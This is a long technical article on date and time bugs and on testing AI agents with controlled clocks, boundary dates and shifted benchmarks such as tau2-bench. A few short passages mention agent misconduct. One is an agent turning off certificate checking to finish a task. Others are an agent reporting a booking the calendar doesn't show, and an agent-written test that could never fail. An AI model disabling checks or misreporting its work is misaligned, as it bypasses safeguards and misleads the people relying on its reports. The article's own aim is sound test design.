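The CGPM had asked its supervisory committee, the CIPM, to draft the second resolution. In March, the CIPM decided to write 20 May 2027 into the draft (CIPM, 2026). According to the minutes, *Session I of the 115th meeting*, it chose the earlier date because of the risk of a negative leap second, and this possibility came to light after 2023. The 2022 resolution had already mentioned the possibility, so what emerged after 2023 was probably how likely it had become.

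Most member states voted for the change (钟, 2026, *国际计量局通过决议*), but it creates problems for some users. Telescopes and satellite trackers rely on data about the Earth's orientation, and older software may treat UTC as close enough to UT1. Some radio stations broadcast the difference between UTC and UT1 in a code that only goes up to 0.9 seconds. The CIPM minutes describe a plan to keep sending the fractional part in the old code and send the whole seconds by other means. A receiver that reads only the old code could then mistake a difference of 1.2 seconds for 0.2. Radio stations have until 2040 to update, and the minutes suggest that satellite navigation systems won't need any change for decades.

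Estimates of when the difference will reach an hour vary widely. 钟 reports an expert view of more than 3,000 years, while Scientific American's experts speak of hundreds. Dickinson says the day is lengthening by 2.3 milliseconds per century. If it started at exactly 86,400 seconds and kept lengthening at that rate, the total difference after *T* centuries would be about 42 × *T*² seconds, which reaches 3,600 after roughly 930 years. The Earth's rotation is too irregular for this figure to be exact, but on any of these estimates the software of 2026 will be out of use by then.

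The 27 leap seconds already in UTC will remain, so subtracting Unix times across one of them will still give a result one second too short. A question about such an interval needs a rule for which answer is correct. A question about the future of leap seconds needs a date, because a model whose training data ends before October 2026 may still answer 2035.

### How a new time zone rule reaches a device

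Time zone rules change far more often than UTC does, and no international conference has to approve the changes. When a government announces a change, someone, often a volunteer in that country, reports it to the tz database's mailing list. Paul Eggert, the maintainer, and other contributors check the report and edit the rules, and IANA publishes a new release. Each release is named with a year and a letter, so 2026c was the third of 2026. Operating system makers then package the release, and automatic updates or administrators install it. A program that loaded the old rules when it started may keep using them until it restarts.

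One computer can hold several copies of the time zone rules. Java comes with its own, as do many applications that use ICU, a widely used library for languages and dates. Microsoft maintains a separate set for Windows. A container, which bundles a program with the files it needs, keeps the rules it had when it was built. An agent's date tool may therefore run in a container from last spring while the user's phone has last week's release.

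Governments announce time zone changes anywhere from days to years in advance. IANA published version 2026c of its time zone database in July, more than three months before Alberta's clocks would have gone back on 1 November. That is enough time for a phone that updates itself, but perhaps not for a hospital system that needs an engineer's approval for every change.

Chile's Aysén Region decided to stay at −03:00 all year, while most of the country went back to −04:00 at the end of 5 April 2025. IANA's release 2025b came out on 22 March, two weeks before the change, and gave the region a new zone, America/Coyhaique, because it no longer shared its clock changes with the capital. A computer in Aysén that was still set to America/Santiago moved its clock back even with the update installed. A program with the older database had no zone named America/Coyhaique, so it might have rejected an appointment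 with that label or fallen back on UTC.

### Lebanon in March 2023

Lebanon was due to put its clocks forward at midnight between 25 and 26 March 2023. On Thursday 23 March the caretaker prime minister, Najib Mikati, postponed the change until the night of 20 April, around the end of Ramadan. The tz database's maintainers published release 2023b with the new date the same day, but most devices could not have received it by Saturday night.

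Disagreement over the announcement caused more trouble than the delay in distributing the update. The Maronite Church, two television channels and several other institutions refused to follow the announcement, and some critics argued that it was unlawful because the cabinet had not approved it. From Sunday, people in Beirut were using two times an hour apart. Eggert notes in the database that Google followed the announcement, Apple ignored it, and Beirut's airport listed two times for each departure. At least one bank used one time for its opening hours and the other for its computers.

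On Monday the government backed down and moved the change to the night of 29 March. The database's maintainers then had to decide how to record Lebanese time for the days in between. Eggert considered giving the country two zones but concluded that this would cause more problems than it solved. Release 2023c, published on 28 March, restored the old rules, so the database now shows Lebanon moving to +03:00 on 26 March, as if there had been no delay.

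That choice suits the many computers that had never received 2023b, but it misdescribes the time used in part of the country. If an office that followed the government held a meeting at 09:00 on Monday 27 March, when its clocks were at +02:00, the meeting took place at 07:00 UTC, which software with current rules displays as 10:00. An agent asked when the meeting took place could correctly give either 09:00, the time on the office clock, or 10:00, the time according to the database. Naming the release makes the reference answer reproducible, but that answer may still differ from the local time attendees used.

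### Samoa's missing Friday

Samoa made a much larger change, with much more notice. In May 2011 its government announced that the country would move to the other side of the International Date Line, mainly to share working days with Australia and New Zealand. Samoans went from Thursday 29 December straight to Saturday 31 December.

| UTC | Offset | Clock in Apia, the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2011, 09:59:59 | −10:00 | Thursday 29 December, 23:59:59 |
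| 30 December 2011, 10:00:00 | +14:00 | Saturday 31 December, 00:00:00 |

Samoa skipped Friday 30 December 2011, which works like a skipped hour except that it lasted a day. A check that catches an impossible hour may miss an impossible date. Any calendar function could have rejected the Azure certificate's expiry date of 29 February 2013, because that date was invalid everywhere. But 30 December 2011 is a valid date in New York, so only a program that looks up Samoa's time zone history can detect that a payment in Samoa could not have fallen due that day.

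Date arithmetic also goes wrong. Noon on 29 December and noon on 31 December are two calendar days apart in Samoa, but only 24 hours passed between them. A program that calculated interest by subtracting dates would have charged for the skipped day. The new offset could also break code written for offsets of at most 12 hours from UTC. A device that missed the update showed the wrong date from then on, even though its minutes and seconds were correct.

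### Why a meeting stored in UTC moves

A rule change can also make existing appointments wrong. IANA advises storing a future appointment as a civil time and a zone name. Suppose that in June 2026 a manager in Calgary arranged a meeting for 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027. Under the rules in force in June, Calgary would be at −07:00 that day, so the meeting would begin at 16:00 UTC. Release 2026c then changed the January offset to −06:00.

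| What the calendar stored | Local time under the old rules | Local time under release 2026c |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 UTC | 09:00 | 10:00 |
| 09:00 in America/Edmonton, the zone for Calgary | 09:00 (16:00 UTC) | 09:00 (15:00 UTC) |

In the top row, the meeting is still stored as 16:00 UTC, but Calgary's offset from UTC has changed. Once the new rules are installed, the manager will see the meeting at 10:00 although nobody rescheduled it. Until then, the calendar will still show 09:00 but send its reminder an hour too late, because 16:00 UTC is now 10:00 in Calgary.

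Storing the time as "09:00−07:00" does not help. It looks like local time, but the fixed offset ties it to 16:00 UTC, just as storing the UTC value would. Calendar invitations can have the same problem. The common iCalendar format lets a sender include a copy of the zone's rules in the invitation, and that copy does not update when the government changes the rules.

Keeping an entry's local civil time is sometimes wrong. If the manager is joining a hearing that a London court has fixed for 16:00 London time, the Calgary entry should move to 10:00 to match. For a rocket launch planned for a certain instant, the calendar should store the time in UTC and calculate every local time from it. The calendar needs a record of which place's clock the people involved agreed to follow, because neither a UTC value nor the tz database contains that information.

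A careful program therefore stores the civil time, its time zone, the calculated UTC instant and the time zone database release used. When a new release arrives, the program can repeat the calculation and list the appointments whose instants have changed, so that their owners can tell the other participants. If only 16:00 UTC is stored, neither a program nor an agent can know whether the manager meant nine o'clock in Calgary or four o'clock in London. The agent would have to find the original request or ask.

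## Choosing test dates that ordinary testing misses

The Zune, Windows Azure and Cloudflare's DNS program all reached customers with date faults, although their makers could have looked up the dangerous dates in advance. A typical test suite, the automatic tests programmers run after each change to a program, easily misses such faults because it runs on the current date, in one time zone, with inputs its author thought of.

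A test suite that reads the real date won't run on a leap day until 29 February 2028, the same day the program's users reach it. Many companies run their tests on servers set to UTC, which has no skipped or repeated hours. Willison, in *Benjamin "Zags" Zagorsky*, a note on a conference talk about Python, points out that a local time without a zone could mean any instant in a 26-hour span, from UTC−12 to UTC+14. A missing zone causes no trouble on a laptop where every program uses the same one, so tests there won't reveal the omission.

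Programmers who write their own tests choose dates based on what they know. In Java date patterns, y means the calendar year and Y means the week year, which is the year the current week belongs to. The two differ only around New Year, so a program that uses the wrong letter shows correct dates until the end of the year, according to GitHub's *Suspicious date format*. A programmer who has never heard of week years has no reason to test New Year's Eve.

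Random dates and times often miss rare cases. If a fraction *p* of the possible inputs triggers a fault, then *n* independent random tests have a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of triggering it. In an ordinary four-year cycle, one day in 1,461 is a 29 February, so 100 random dates include one about 6.6% of the time. An hour skipped when clocks go forward is one of 8,760 in a 365-day year, so 1,000 random local times from that year hit it about 10.8% of the time. For a 95% chance, a tester would need about 4,400 random dates to include a 29 February, or 26,000 random times to hit the skipped hour.

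Testers have to choose which dates to try on an AI agent, because the agent may take minutes over a single task and every run costs money. By contrast, a computer can run an ordinary date function 26,000 times in seconds.

### A study of 151 date and time bugs

Shrey Tiwari of Carnegie Mellon University and five colleagues published *It's About Time* in 2025 because they had found no systematic study of date and time bugs in real software. They collected 151 bugs from open-source Python projects on GitHub and read each bug and its fix. They classified the bugs by the concept involved, the operation the code was performing and the root cause, and assessed how severe they were and how easy they were to detect.

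Time zone mistakes contributed to more of the bugs than any other factor. In most cases, the code had created a date or time value incorrectly. The programmer had often misunderstood some part of a library, such as its default settings or how it handled an unusual case. Most bugs were within a single function and could be fixed with a few lines of simple code.

In *Ten Python datetime pitfalls, and what libraries are (not) doing about it*, Bovenberg, who wrote the whenever library, gives an example of such a misunderstanding. Someone in Paris sleeps through the night when the clocks go forward. A program subtracts bedtime from waking time and gets 9 hours, although only 8 have passed. When two times have the same time zone, Python subtracts the clock readings and ignores the change in UTC offset. Python's designers intended this, but many programmers expect the elapsed time. Python also accepts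 a local time in a skipped hour without raising an error.

The 151 bugs include only those that somebody noticed and repaired, which probably affects the ranking. Users abroad can run into a time zone fault every day, but they can notice and report a leap-day fault only once every four years. *PROBE* (2026), a study of coding agents as bug finders, found that the agents found different bugs from those that maintainers fix. It treated the 2,445 repaired bugs in its data as a lower bound on the number present and could not estimate an upper bound. The Python study therefore supports testing several time zones but does not justify skipping leap days.

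Tiwari and his colleagues also concluded that static analysis, which examines code without running it, could find common kinds of serious date bugs. GitHub's CodeQL tool already looks for some of them. GitHub's *Unsafe year argument for 'DateTime' constructor* describes a check for code that builds a new date by doing arithmetic on part of an old one. Azure's guest agent had this kind of bug in 2012. GitHub rates the check's precision as medium, so some false alarms are likely. *Arithmetic operation assumes 365 days per year* describes another check, for code that ignores leap years.

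Other tools check for time zone mistakes and timestamp overflow. Astral's *call-datetime-utcnow (DTZ003)* rule warns Python programmers when they use a function that returns the current UTC time without a time zone attached. *Automatic Repair Of Timestamp Comparisons* (2019) describes a program that found 246 comparisons at risk from timestamp overflow in 20 Java projects and corrected them all without relying on tests.

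Static analysis takes little effort, so it makes sense to run it on an agent's tools before testing the agent. However, it finds only mistakes that someone has already described, and it can't check a date that a language model writes directly into an email, because there is no code to examine.

### Listing the boundaries

A tester first lists the rules in force and the moments when each one changes the right answer. The calendar includes leap days, month and year ends, and century years such as 2100 that have no leap day. The tz database lists each zone's clock changes. The tester has to check how the program and its files store each number to find counter limits. A business may also have its own rules, such as making invoices due on the last day of the month.

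The tester then picks a value just before each boundary, one at it and one just after.

| Rule | Just before | At the boundary | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap day | 28 February 2028 | 29 February 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| Day 366 | 30 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Century without a leap day | 28 February 2100 | 29 February 2100, which does not exist | 1 March 2100 |
| Skipped hour, New York, 14 March 2027 | 01:59:59 | 02:30:00, which does not occur | 03:00:00 |
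| Repeated hour, New York, 7 November 2027 | 00:59:59 | 01:30:00, first and second time | 02:00:00 |
| 32-bit Unix time, 19 January 2038, UTC | 03:14:06 | 03:14:07, the last valid second | 03:14:08 |

The repeated hour needs two tests at the boundary, so the table gives 19 tests in all. The neighbouring values catch off-by-one comparisons, such as "more than 365" written instead of "at least 365". Off-by-one and boundary errors were the largest class of bugs in *PBT-Bench* (2026), with 65 of the 365 bugs planted in Python libraries, five of which handle dates and times. That share partly reflects what the researchers chose to plant, though they modelled the bugs on patterns common in open-source projects.

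An ordinary-looking input may produce a result that falls on a boundary. For example, a request to repeat a payment one month after 31 January leads to 31 February, which does not exist. For each boundary, the tester should therefore also work backwards to find an everyday request that would reach it.

The reference answer for a date test can depend on rules specific to one program. *ev-flow* (2026), which generates artificial data about electric-car charging, stores everything in a fixed year without a leap day, so it turns 29 February into 1 March. A test that expected 28 February would fail the program even though it follows its own documentation. The program also raises an error for any local time that the clocks skip or repeat.

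The list of test dates needs to be revised whenever the rules change. A list written before the October 2026 vote may still include future leap seconds. Past leap seconds still belong on the list if the program handles old records.

### Combining dates with other conditions

Some faults appear only when two particular values are combined. *Defect Prediction Guided Search-Based Software Testing* (2021) describes one in a Java date library function that converts a number of hours and a number of minutes into an offset from UTC. Zero hours and −15 minutes should give −00:15, but the function raised an error. The same line of code correctly raises an error for 5 hours and −15 minutes, because the signs conflict. A programmer could therefore test the faulty line and still miss the fault.

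The week-year mistake also depends on a combination, in this case of date and locale, the setting for language and regional conventions. GitHub describes Y as the international standard's week year, but Java applies the week rules of the user's locale. With American settings, a program that uses Y labels 31 December 2028 as 31 December 2029. With British settings, it gets that date right but labels 1 January 2027 as 1 January 2026. American settings give the correct year for 1 January 2027, so a tester who tried only that combination would miss the mistake.

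Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three dates, three time zones, three locales and three input formats give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Pairwise testing uses a smaller set in which every value of one factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. Here, nine tests are enough:

| Test | Date | Time zone | Locale | Input format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 February 2028 | America/New_York | US | Year-month-day |
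| 2 | 29 February 2028 | Asia/Kolkata | UK | Numbers in local order |
| 3 | 29 February 2028 | Pacific/Apia | Japan | Month in words |
| 4 | 31 December 2028 | America/New_York | UK | Month in words |
| 5 | 31 December 2028 | Asia/Kolkata | Japan | Year-month-day |
| 6 | 31 December 2028 | Pacific/Apia | US | Numbers in local order |
| 7 | 1 January 2027 | America/New_York | Japan | Numbers in local order |
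| 8 | 1 January 2027 | Asia/Kolkata | US | Month in words |
| 9 | 1 January 2027 | Pacific/Apia | UK | Year-month-day |

Tests 5, 6 and 9 would expose the week-year mistake. Covering every pair of values instead of every combination saves more tests as the number of values grows. With 20 dates, 12 zones, 6 locales and 5 formats, there are 7,200 combinations, but 240 tests can cover every pair. At least 240 are needed because the dates and zones alone form 240 pairs.

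Pairwise testing can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. For instance, the table never combines 29 February with Apia and British settings, so its tests would miss a fault that needed all three. If such a fault could cause serious harm, the tester can add that combination by hand or cover every three-way combination, which takes more tests.

Some pairs also make no sense. For example, New York skips 02:30 on 14 March 2027, but that is an ordinary time in Tokyo, so a clock change and its zone have to stay together as one value. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) describes CivilTime-Bench, a test for language models that takes this approach. It lists zones for each kind of boundary and combines them with different durations. The zones include Lord Howe Island in Australia, where clocks change by only half an hour.

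### Property-based testing and fuzzing

The tests so far need a reference answer for each input. In property-based testing, the programmer instead states a property, a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a library generates inputs to search for a counterexample. Checking a property often requires no reference answer. For example, the time between two instants must be the same whichever time zone a program displays them in. A test of this property would have caught the error in the Paris example, because the same night lasts 8 hours in UTC and 9 in the program's Paris calculation.

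Another useful property is the round trip. A program that converts an instant to local time and back should get the original instant. If it drops the offset on the way, it cannot distinguish the two instants that New York clocks show as 01:30 on 7 November 2027, and at least one of them will come back wrong. A round-trip test misses the error if the program uses the same wrong offset in both directions, because the errors cancel out.

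Hypothesis, the main property-based testing library for Python, tries 100 examples by default. It does not pick dates with exactly equal probability, so the odds given earlier are only approximate here, but a tester still cannot count on 100 examples to include a leap day. It is better to have the library draw perhaps half its dates from the boundary list and the rest at random, in case the list is incomplete.

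A related method, fuzzing, uses a program called a fuzzer to feed software huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watch for crashes and freezes. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. With 10,000 random day counts, a fuzzer would have about a 99.9% chance of hitting the last day of a leap year at least once and freezing the Zune's loop. But a fuzzer detects a meeting booked for the wrong hour only if someone adds a property to check.

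A test with random inputs may fail once and then pass for weeks. Such failures can come from real bugs, though programmers are tempted to ignore them. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, traced one to a bug in the way Java formats dates and times. The test system should save the input, time zone and locale of every run so that programmers can repeat a failure.

### An AI agent that writes its own tests

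Good properties are hard to think of, which is one reason programmers use them less than ordinary examples. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave this job to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025. The agent read a package's code and documentation, proposed properties that they supported, and wrote and ran Hypothesis tests. It then reviewed the failures and reported those it judged to be genuine bugs.

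The agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages, including the standard date module, and wrote 984 bug reports. An automatic grader scored the reports, and two of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 56% of the sample to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers, though they often disagreed before discussing the cases. Of the 21 reports with the top score on a later scale, 18 were valid.

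Each report cost $5.56, and the researchers estimated a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. Their estimate applies the 56% rate to all the reports, although the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth. If none of those were valid, each valid bug would cost about $12.40, still far less than an hour of a programmer's time.

One of the five reports the researchers sent to maintainers was about dateutil, a Python library that can calculate the date of Easter. The agent had assumed that Easter always falls on a Sunday in March or April. For 2480, dateutil's Orthodox method gave 5 May, and its Julian method gave 19 April, which Python treats as a Friday.

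The agent was wrong that Orthodox Easter cannot fall in May. The two results are the same day, because the Julian calendar will be 16 days behind the Gregorian one in 2480, which makes Julian 19 April the same as Sunday 5 May in the Gregorian calendar. Python gives 19 April as a Friday because it treats every date as Gregorian. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, though they agreed it was confusing. Maaz and colleagues list the case under reported bugs and include this reply, so it should not count as a confirmed bug.

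The agent's test also has a flaw that the paper does not mention. As printed, the code ignores every exception, and in Python a failed check raises an exception, so the test could never fail. It is worth running any test, whether written by a person or an agent, once against a deliberately broken version of the program to confirm that the test fails.

### Certificates, locales and full disks

Testers can use the same procedure for other conditions that rarely change but break programs when they do. A security certificate, for example, is valid only between two stated times. The tester tries a connection just before the certificate's last valid second, during that second and just after it. The tester then does the same around the start time, because a computer whose clock is behind may reject a new certificate as not yet valid. An agent that encounters an expired certificate should report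 the problem instead of turning off certificate checking to finish its task.

Machine settings can also change a date. Japan's traditional calendar restarts its count of years with each emperor's reign, or era, and the current era, Reiwa, began on 1 May 2019. GitHub's *Mishandling the Japanese era start date* describes Windows code that doesn't specify an era, so the date it returns depends on whether the computer's registry, where Windows stores settings, includes Reiwa. The code reads 1 May of year 1 as 2019 on an updated machine, but as 1989, in the previous era, on one without the update. The tester needs both machines, because on either one alone the program gives the same answer every time.

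For a full disk, the boundary is the amount of free space a task needs. The tester leaves just enough room for the agent's output in one run and slightly too little in another, then checks whether the agent notices the incomplete file in the second run. Pairwise testing can combine low disk space with the other conditions, including date changes. For example, a program that starts a new log file at midnight may run normally on a nearly full disk and fail only when the date changes.

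### How much weight rare dates deserve

Leap day, 29 February, is worth several tests even though it comes only once in four years, partly because it arrives for all users at once. Suppose a service handles a million bookings a day. A fault that spoils one random booking in 1,461 affects about 684 a day, which staff might correct by hand. A fault that spoils every booking on 29 February affects the same total over four years, but all million bookings fail on one day.

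Backup servers do not help, as Azure's failure showed, because they have the same date and usually run the same code. Many agents also share one underlying model, so a mistake in one company's agent may appear in thousands of others on the same day.

Faults that depend on UTC occur everywhere at once, while those that depend on the local date appear in each time zone as the date changes there, over a span of 26 hours. New Zealand is among the first countries to reach each new date, so its fuel pump failures in 2024 could serve as an early warning for companies further west. With a few hours' notice, a company can warn its staff but can seldom repair and test a program.

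The objection does hold for some dates. PHP's error in February of the year 0 affects almost nobody, and a company that only books meetings can ignore it. Testers should give a boundary date more weight when more people depend on the result and when a mistake would be harder to undo. They should also report boundary results separately from ordinary ones. An agent that passes all 950 ordinary tests and fails all 50 on boundary dates still scores 95% overall, even though all its users could get a wrong answer on the same day.

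## Controlling the clock and scoring the results

To test how an agent handles 29 February 2028 before that day arrives, a tester needs a controlled clock, which the tester sets and which the agent and all its tools read. The tester also needs a correct answer for each task and a way to separate the effect of the date from chance.

### Why a test needs a fixed date

Day.js, a JavaScript date library, can describe a time relative to the present, as in "4 months ago". A user reported that it gave the wrong phrase for 16:00 UTC on 30 April 2020 when two particular add-ons were loaded. *MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) used this report, among many others, to check whether coding agents can turn a bug description into a test. A generated test counts as a success only if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code.

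In one successful run, the agent loaded both add-ons and used the MockDate library to set the current time to midnight UTC on 22 August 2020. The faulty code then returned "Infinity years ago", and the repaired code returned "4 months ago".

Without the fixed date, this test would have worked for only about a month. Day.js rounds to the nearest month, so "4 months ago" was the right phrase from mid-August to mid-September 2020. In December 2026 the repaired code would return "7 years ago", and the test would fail with or without the repair.

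Three other runs of the same agent produced an empty test file or no test. Kusama and colleagues present the case as an example of setup that a bug report doesn't mention. The successful run supports that reading, but the three failed runs stopped too early to show whether the clock caused the failures.

### Frozen, running and simulated clocks

A frozen clock always gives the same reading. This suits calculations, because "three weeks from today" has one answer however long the agent takes. Tasks that involve waiting need a moving clock. For example, a program that checks for new mail every five minutes will never check again if the clock stays at 09:00. Debian's *FAKETIME(1)*, the manual for a command that gives a program a false date, warns that freezing the clock may break the application.

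A running clock starts at a chosen moment and then ticks normally, so the result depends on the agent's speed. If the clock starts at 23:58 on 28 February and the agent takes three minutes, the date in its prompt will be wrong before it finishes. That may be useful in a test of how the agent handles midnight. In other tests, the tester should start the clock several hours away from midnight in both local time and UTC to avoid a date change during the run.

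With a simulated clock, the test environment controls when time moves. *SimuHome* (2025), a simulated house for testing smart-home agents, advances in steps of 0.1 seconds and can run faster than real time to reach a future event. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an environment with its own time manager, in which events such as a friend's message occur at fixed times or at a set delay after another event. In each environment, the same starting conditions and agent actions produce the same behavior.

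*SCLATE*, by Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple (2026), describes a system with a simulated clock that runs at normal speed while the agent works and jumps to the next scheduled event when nothing is running. A test covering 30 working days over 40 calendar days took a median of 5.9 real hours.

The jumps must not skip work the agent has scheduled for itself. In one run, the clock jumped 15.6 hours to 02:00, when the agent's memory system was due to consolidate its notes. The clock ran for the one second the consolidation took, then jumped eight hours to the morning.

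Because the clock runs while the model generates text, a slow connection to the model uses up simulated time. Jung and colleagues note that their scores on the Gaia2 tasks therefore partly reflect the speed of each model's provider. A tester who wants to measure only the agent's decisions can stop the clock during each call to the model, but this hides delays that real users would experience.

### Making every source agree on the date

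A test is unfair if the agent's sources for the date contradict one another by accident. The table lists the main ones.

| Source | How to control it | What happens if it keeps the real date |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Fill in the date from the controlled clock | The agent starts from the wrong day |
| System clock | Use a mock, a fake clock or a virtual machine | Commands contradict the prompt |
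| Bookings, calendars and other tool data | Move the dates, then recalculate the answers | Future flights lie in the past |
| File times | Set them when creating the test files | The "newest" file may be dated two years ago |
| Certificates and login tokens | Issue test versions valid on the simulated date | Connections fail |
| Search results | Use a stored collection of pages | Pages describe a different present |

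Many tests set the date only in the prompt. MetaClaw, a benchmark that follows an agent through 30 working days, originally wrote dates into the agent's instructions. Jung and colleagues replaced them with a simulated system clock, so that file times and the expiry of temporary data followed the same calendar. They confirmed from the logs of three commercial and open-source agent programs that the simulated date reached the system prompt and the command line. It also reached the timestamps in two memory systems.

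Certificates need particular care because agents usually reach their model over an encrypted connection. Certificates for public websites last at most a little over a year. If a tester in December 2026 sets the clock to 29 February 2028, the agent will reject them all as expired, including the model provider's. One solution is to send calls to the model through a separate program that keeps the real time.

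Moving the clock is convenient when the test is about the certificate itself. Ecosyste.ms' *libtimefreeze* describes a tool that lets a tester create one certificate and make it valid or expired by changing only the fake date. The valid and expired runs therefore use the same certificate.

Search results are harder to control. If the simulated date is in the past, a live search engine will return pages written after it, so the tester can use a stored collection of earlier pages instead. If the date is in the future, no pages from that date exist yet, so the tester can write a few for the test or turn search off in both the ordinary and the boundary runs.

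Before scoring anything, the tester should start the environment and check the date in every source by running the `date` command, creating a file, querying each tool and saving the exact text that reaches the model. A mismatch found at this stage takes minutes to fix, but one found later can invalidate every run.

### What mocks and fake clocks cannot change

A library mock replaces the date functions of one programming language during a test. MockDate does this for JavaScript and time-machine for Python. A mock is quick to set up and needs no special privileges, but it affects only the program that loads it. If a Python agent runs `date` on the command line, it gets the real date.

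Even within one program, a mock may miss some functions that read the clock. Python's `date.today()` used to get the time from a function that the time-machine library replaced, as the library's maintainer explains in *Python: time-machine 3.3.0 lets your tests time-travel even faster*. Python 3.15 changed `date.today()` to read the system clock directly, so it returned the real date while other functions still returned the fake one. Version 3.3.0 of time-machine fixed this.

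By default, freezegun, an older Python library for the same purpose, freezes the clock, while time-machine lets it run. Anyone who moves tests from one to the other without accounting for this difference will change what the tests measure.

A tester who controls the agent's code can avoid mocks. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) concerns software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions and don't need to contain a language model. It recommends that such agents get the time only from their environment and never read the system clock or call a sleep function. The environment should also supply random numbers, so a tester can reproduce a failure exactly. This works well for new code, but few people can rewrite a commercial agent.

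System-level fake clocks work on unmodified programs. libfaketime (2022) loads before a program starts, intercepts its requests for the time and returns a date that the tester chose. It can also adjust file times, and commands that the program starts inherit the setting. It has several limits that matter for agents:

- It does not affect programs that carry their own copy of the system library or that run with another user's privileges. Programs written in Go often bypass it as well. An agent could therefore see 2028 from `date` and 2026 from another command in the same window.
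- In the mode that starts a running clock at a chosen time, each new program starts again from that time. Agents usually start a new program for every command, so `date` would give the same answer after an hour's work unless the tester sets an option called `FAKETIME_DONT_RESET`.
- Its "y" unit means 365 days. On 5 December 2026, "+2y" gives 4 December 2028, because 29 February 2028 falls in between.
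- Java programs usually hang unless the tester tells it not to change the monotonic clock.

Containers do not solve the problem, because they share the host machine's wall clock. Linux can give a container a separate "time namespace", but the only clocks that Linux man-pages' *time_namespaces(7)* lists for it are the monotonic clock and the clock that counts time since start-up. CS50's *time_namespaces*, a university course's copy of the same manual, adds that the developers left out the wall clock because of the complexity and overhead. A virtual machine has its own wall clock, which Go programs read as other programs do. The tester must turn off time synchronization, or the virtual machine will correct its date within minutes.

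None of these methods affects the model provider's servers. If the provider adds the real date to the model's instructions there, the tester may see the effect only in the agent's answers. Testers can check for this by asking the model for the date in a trial run and seeing whether it gives the real one.

The control system can change the results, so the tester should compare results with and without it on ordinary tasks. Jung and colleagues ran one agent on 50 Gaia2 tasks, seven times each, in the original environment and in two versions of their own. Two runs of a task gave different results about as often in different environments as in the same one. This suggests that any effect of the new clock was small compared with the agent's normal variation, though the test would not reveal a difference of one or two percentage points.

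### Shifting the dates in tau2-bench

A tester can move the dates in an existing benchmark instead of writing new tasks. Tau2-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, is a natural candidate. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best agents. Saturation is useful in a date-shift experiment because an agent that passes nearly every original task has plenty of room to do worse.

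In the airline tasks of the original tau-bench, the agent's instructions give the current time as 15:00 EST on 15 May 2024. To move this to 29 February 2028, the tester adds 1,385 days to every date. This also changes the day of the week from Wednesday to Tuesday and moves the date almost four years ahead. If the agent then does worse, the cause could be the leap day, the different weekday or the later year.

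A better comparison uses two shifted versions. Adding 1,378 days gives 22 February 2028, which is also a Tuesday and is one week before the leap day. The two versions are almost equally far in the future, so a difference between their results is much more likely to come from the leap day.

The abbreviation "EST" in the instructions is also ambiguous. In May, New York is on daylight saving time, so 15:00 EST is strictly 16:00 on the city's clocks. Under a rule that allows free cancellation for 24 hours after booking, a booking made near the limit could then be either eligible or ineligible. The tester should replace "EST" with a numeric offset in every version.

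A shift also has to cover everything that contains a date, including the customer's request, the flight database, existing reservations and the expected answer. If the tester moves the request but leaves the flights in 2024, the agent may ask for the right flight and get a "flight not available" error. The task then counts as a failure, although the agent did nothing wrong. This error is therefore weak evidence against an agent until the tester has checked the flight data for the shifted date.

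When testers move a test to a new date, they need to recalculate the expected answer rather than shift it by the same number of days. For example, one month after 15 May 2024 is 15 June, 31 days later. Adding 1,385 days to both dates gives 29 February and 31 March 2028. But one month after 29 February is 29 March under the usual rule, so a tester who only shifted the answer would mark the correct date wrong.

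Testers can catch such faults by running the known correct sequence of tool calls in the shifted environment, without a model. If the sequence produces an error or ends in the wrong state, the task is broken. The tester should repair the task or remove it from both versions before looking at any agent's score.

Some of the original tasks were already faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for tau-bench keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The researchers removed the others because of wrong answer keys, unclear instructions and similar problems, including past dates that made the requested action impossible. A task that is impossible in both the original and shifted versions lowers both scores without affecting the difference between them. But if shifting the dates makes the task possible in only one version, the resulting difference in scores will look like an effect of the date.

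The tester should also record the benchmark's release, because results from different releases may not be comparable. EvalScope's *tau2-bench* guide uses version 0.2.0 and mentions a successor, tau3-bench.

### Writing the reference answers

The agent's tools should use the same release of the tz database as the code that produces the reference answers. Otherwise the agent could apply Calgary's old rules correctly and still be marked wrong.

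CivilTime-Bench, the language model test introduced earlier, fixes the release and specifies how to answer when a local time does not occur or occurs twice. Depending on the question, the correct answer for a repeated time is the first instant, the second, both or the word ABSTAIN. The question has to include the rule because a model has no other way to determine which answer will be scored as correct.

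Reference answers can be wrong even when the rules for them are written down. According to *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, 964 of the 1,134 reference answers for ambiguous times in the benchmark's main test set list the same instant twice. The scorer reduces the duplicates to one instant before comparing it with the model's answer. If the local time in the question does occur twice, the scorer will mark a model wrong for correctly giving both instants and right for giving only the listed one.

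A simple check that every answer for a repeated hour contains two different instants would have flagged these items. Calculating each answer with two separate libraries and examining the disagreements by hand also helps, but it cannot catch an error in the tz database, which both libraries would share.

Scorers should count wrong answers separately from badly formatted or missing ones. In CivilTime-Bench, GPT-5-nano scored 76.6% on 500 questions when its prompt contained two worked examples, and 67.8% when it contained eight. The eight-example run scored lower because it returned only 412 answers, while the two-example run returned 478. Among the returned answers, about 82% were correct with eight examples and about 80% with two.

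### Checking the final state

An agent may report that it has booked a meeting for 09:00 when the calendar is empty or shows a meeting at 10:00. The scorer should therefore read the calendar. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, takes this approach in its version of tau2-bench's telephone-company tasks, comparing the environment's final state with the desired state.

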